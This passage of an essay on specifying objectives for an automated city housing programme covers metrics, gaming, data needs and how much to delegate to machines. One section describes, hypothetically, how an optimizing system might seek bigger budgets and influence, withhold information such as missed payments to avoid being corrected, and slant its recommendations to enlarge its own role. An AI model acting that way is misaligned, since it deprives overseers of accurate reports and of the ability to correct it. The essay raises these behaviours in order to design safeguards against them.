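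The clause on groups prevents officials from improving the figures by redrawing the groups, because nobody can change whether their parents rented or owned decades ago. It also avoids a meaningless comparison between current renters and current owners, whose gap in ownership would be 100 points by definition. Other circumstances also matter, so the city should publish results by race and sex as well. Otherwise, a plan could help white renters' children and leave black renters' children where they were. Immigrants who arrived as adults are in neither group and would need separate figures, although the floor protects the districts they live in.

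To make the causal claim, the city must state what it thinks causes the gap, which critics can then test. If the claim is right, lower deposits should narrow the gap between renters' children and owners' children of the same age and income who want to buy. If the gap stays the same, the city has misunderstood the cause and should revise the plan before spending more money on it.

The specification needs several outcomes because a lender could raise home ownership by approving people who will soon lose their homes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economic research about jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary repairs. In such cases, an employer may do better to reward the measurable task less, or not at all. The city might therefore publish the number of new owners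 but not pay a contractor for each one.

The floor prevents levelling down, but choosing what it protects is harder. If it protected the value of existing houses, it would rule out most ways of making homes cheaper. The clause above protects security and affordability instead, so a couple who intended to sell their house to pay for retirement could lose money under a plan that fully complies with the clause. They would have a reasonable complaint, and the city would have to defend its choice or compensate them.

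The time horizon should be neither too short nor open-ended. A two-year horizon would nearly always favour grants over new flats, which take longer to plan and build. If there were no horizon, the city could keep promising results forever. A fixed date provides the stopping rule that Rittel and Webber found missing, although a programme that narrows the gap only in its twelfth year would count as a failure.

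The persistence test detects permanent dependence on subsidy, because a gap that only grants were holding down will widen again when they stop. The test suspends only payments meant to offset the gap, so other permanent spending, such as a city's annual school budget, doesn't count as dependence. The specification has to list in advance which payments will stop. Otherwise, officials could rename a grant as a permanent housing service and keep paying it during the test.

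The test would also need unusually good data. If the city ran two separate surveys, each with 1,000 people from each group, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 6 percentage points, too large to detect an increase from 2 points to 4. Property registers linked to old school or tax records could cover nearly everyone, but with some loss of privacy. Interest rates might change during the five years, so the city would also need a comparison, such as districts chosen by lot where grants continue. People in the other districts would then go without help so that the city could measure the difference. Rittel and Webber warned that planners cannot experiment freely, because every attempt changes people's lives.

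The revision clause covers what the other clauses missed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more or to let a third party fill the gaps. One gap in the city's specification is that a renter's daughter who gave up on the city and bought a house 200 miles away counts as a success, even if she wanted to stay. A resident could point this out at a hearing, and the council could start recording how many people left unwillingly. To stop officials from claiming success by changing the definition, the city should keep publishing the original figures alongside any new ones.

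The council also needs its own sources of information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an economic model that distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the practical ability to do so. A council that relied on the housing system for all its figures would have formal authority but very little real authority.

### Why the specification must limit the means

More money, data and authority would help a system achieve almost any social goal. A system that looks for the most effective plan may therefore seek them, even if nobody designed it to seek power. Suppose that the housing system can narrow the gap by 1 point a year with its present budget, or spend two years persuading officials to double its budget and then narrow the gap by 2 points a year. Over three years, the first plan narrows the gap by 3 points and the second by 2. Over ten years, the totals are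 10 and 16. Seeking influence is the better plan over any period longer than four years, so it is also the better plan for an open-ended goal, which has no time limit.

The city's ten-year horizon is long enough for the second plan to win, and a horizon of less than four years would be too short for most building projects. Shortening the horizon is therefore a poor way to remove this incentive, and the specification has to limit the means directly instead.

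A system may also gain by resisting correction, because a new objective will usually look bad by the standard of the original one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system that expects people to rewrite its objective might withhold information to prevent the change. In the city, it could leave out of a report that many new owners were behind on their payments. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called their analysis of powerful strategic systems speculative, because in 2018 nobody knew how, or whether, such systems would develop. But they argue that a milder conflict arises whenever a stated objective differs from what people want.

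Good intentions wouldn't remove the danger. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) imagine a perfectly altruistic operator of a system, who becomes a dictator if they misjudge what society wants or if society changes its mind. The same would be true of a housing system that kept working towards home ownership after residents had decided they preferred secure renting.

Human housing departments also lobby for bigger budgets, and sometimes they are right to. But voters can remove the politicians who run them, and journalists can question their staff. A machine that could write persuasively to every resident would be harder to keep in check.

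The specification lists the actions the system may take, because a list of banned actions would have to anticipate every route to influence. The permitted list leaves out some useful actions, such as negotiating with banks for lower deposits, but the council can add these later. The system can still exert influence through its recommendations. It could exaggerate the benefits of rules that would enlarge its own role, so someone else should forecast and evaluate those rules' effects.

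### How much to hand to a machine

People who accept all of these clauses may still disagree about how much of the work a machine should do. The most ambitious position is to give it the full objective and let it find the best plan. Supporters of this position can point out that a machine could consider far more combinations of building rules, grants and sites than any committee. Writing the objective down also exposes choices that officials might prefer to leave vague. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) note in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* that formal models can give people a chance to contest the values in those models.

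Society may have no complete objective to write down. Korinek and Balwit recall a result that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose one resident ranks grants above new flats and new flats above rent control. A second prefers new flats, then rent control, then grants. A third prefers rent control, then grants, then new flats. Majorities then prefer grants to new flats, new flats to rent control, and rent control to grants, so voting produces no consistent order. Kenneth Arrow later proved that every method of combining people's rankings that meets a few reasonable conditions can produce this kind of inconsistency, unless one person dictates the result.

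Korinek and Balwit suggest following only the preferences on which society largely agrees, which form a partial ranking like Sen's. A machine could use this ranking to reject a plan that raises evictions and helps nobody, but not to choose between grants and new flats. The council could settle that choice by a vote, and the objective would then record a political decision that the next council could reverse.

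A more cautious approach is to give machines bounded tasks that people can audit, such as finding plots where current rules prevent flats, or ranking grant applications. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) observes that it is easier to match a system to people's goals when its task is narrow and few people have conflicting interests in it. LaCroix's example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Similarly, an auditor can check a list of plots against the planning rules.

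Even a small task, however, can require a choice between competing ideas of fairness. Suppose the city can afford one grant to help a family keep its home. The grant would cut one family's risk of losing its home from 50 to 20 per cent, or another's from 90 to 80 per cent. A system that minimises the expected number of lost homes will help the first family, while one that minimises the highest risk will help the second. Abebe and colleagues report that two such defensible objectives for subsidies can rank households in opposite orders. An auditor could confirm that the system followed its rule without noticing that someone had chosen the rule.

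Bounded tasks can also distract from larger ones. Abebe and colleagues warn that equalising college offers between groups might replace the harder work of improving schools in poor neighbourhoods. Similarly, a city might allocate housing grants well for ten years without ever changing the rules that limit building.

A third position would let machines diagnose structural inequality but not act on it. Abebe and colleagues propose diagnosis as one of four roles for computing, along with making definitions explicit, showing what technology cannot do, and drawing attention to old problems through new technology. They do not say that machines should only diagnose, but their evidence shows that diagnosis can be useful by itself. After researchers found that commercial face-analysis programs performed worse on women and people with darker skin, Microsoft and IBM reported improvements, and some governments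 restricted the use of face recognition. A system that only diagnoses also has fewer opportunities to seek influence.

But knowing about a problem doesn't solve it. Abebe and colleagues give the example of homelessness, whose extent is well known but which societies lack the will or consensus to address. A diagnostic measure can also become a target. When one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's, American regulators treat this as strong evidence of disparate impact. An employer that hires half its male applicants has to hire at least 40 per cent of its female applicants to pass this check. Some employers now aim for the ratio itself and overlook other forms of discrimination. The city's 5-point threshold could have the same effect.

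The fourth position is that political institutions should set the goal. LaCroix argues that asking whether a system is "aligned" with human values makes little sense until someone specifies how closely, with whose values and what may be sacrificed to achieve it. A lending program might serve a bank's shareholders well but its loan applicants badly. LaCroix traces such failures to poor objectives, unequal access to information and conflicts between the people involved, and holds that only continuing oversight can manage all of these. Korinek and Balwit likewise distinguish direct alignment, in which a system serves its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also accounts for everyone else it affects. They want governments to set rules for AI systems as well as for the companies that operate them, partly because a program can be easier to check for bias than individual loan officers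 are.

LaCroix goes further and claims that for sufficiently complex goals, it is impossible in principle to measure how far a system departs from what people want. LaCroix argues that anyone who could measure the difference would use the measurement to write a better objective. This may rule out a perfect measure, but useful comparisons are still possible without one, as in Sen's Picasso example. Obermeyer and colleagues found a better stand-in for medical need without a perfect measure of it.

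A more serious difficulty is that political institutions help to create structural inequality. In the hypothetical city, an elected council passed the limits on building flats. LaCroix concedes that even a fair procedure may not be enough, because people with more power, expertise and information will have more influence over it. Korinek and Balwit's approach has a similar weakness, because where society disagrees, the partial ranking doesn't determine what to do and the existing rules stay in force by default.

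The city's specification combines parts of all four positions. It sets out the full objective in a public document that binds both the council and the machine, but it gives the machine only two bounded tasks and has independent analysts diagnose the results. This protects residents better from a machine that misreads the goal than from their own council. If homeowners hold most of the seats and their houses lose value, they can use the revision clause to end the plan. Removing the clause would be worse, because nobody could correct a mistake. The council could instead require a two-thirds majority for any change, or reserve some seats at the hearings for renters, but its homeowning majority would first have to vote for those protections.
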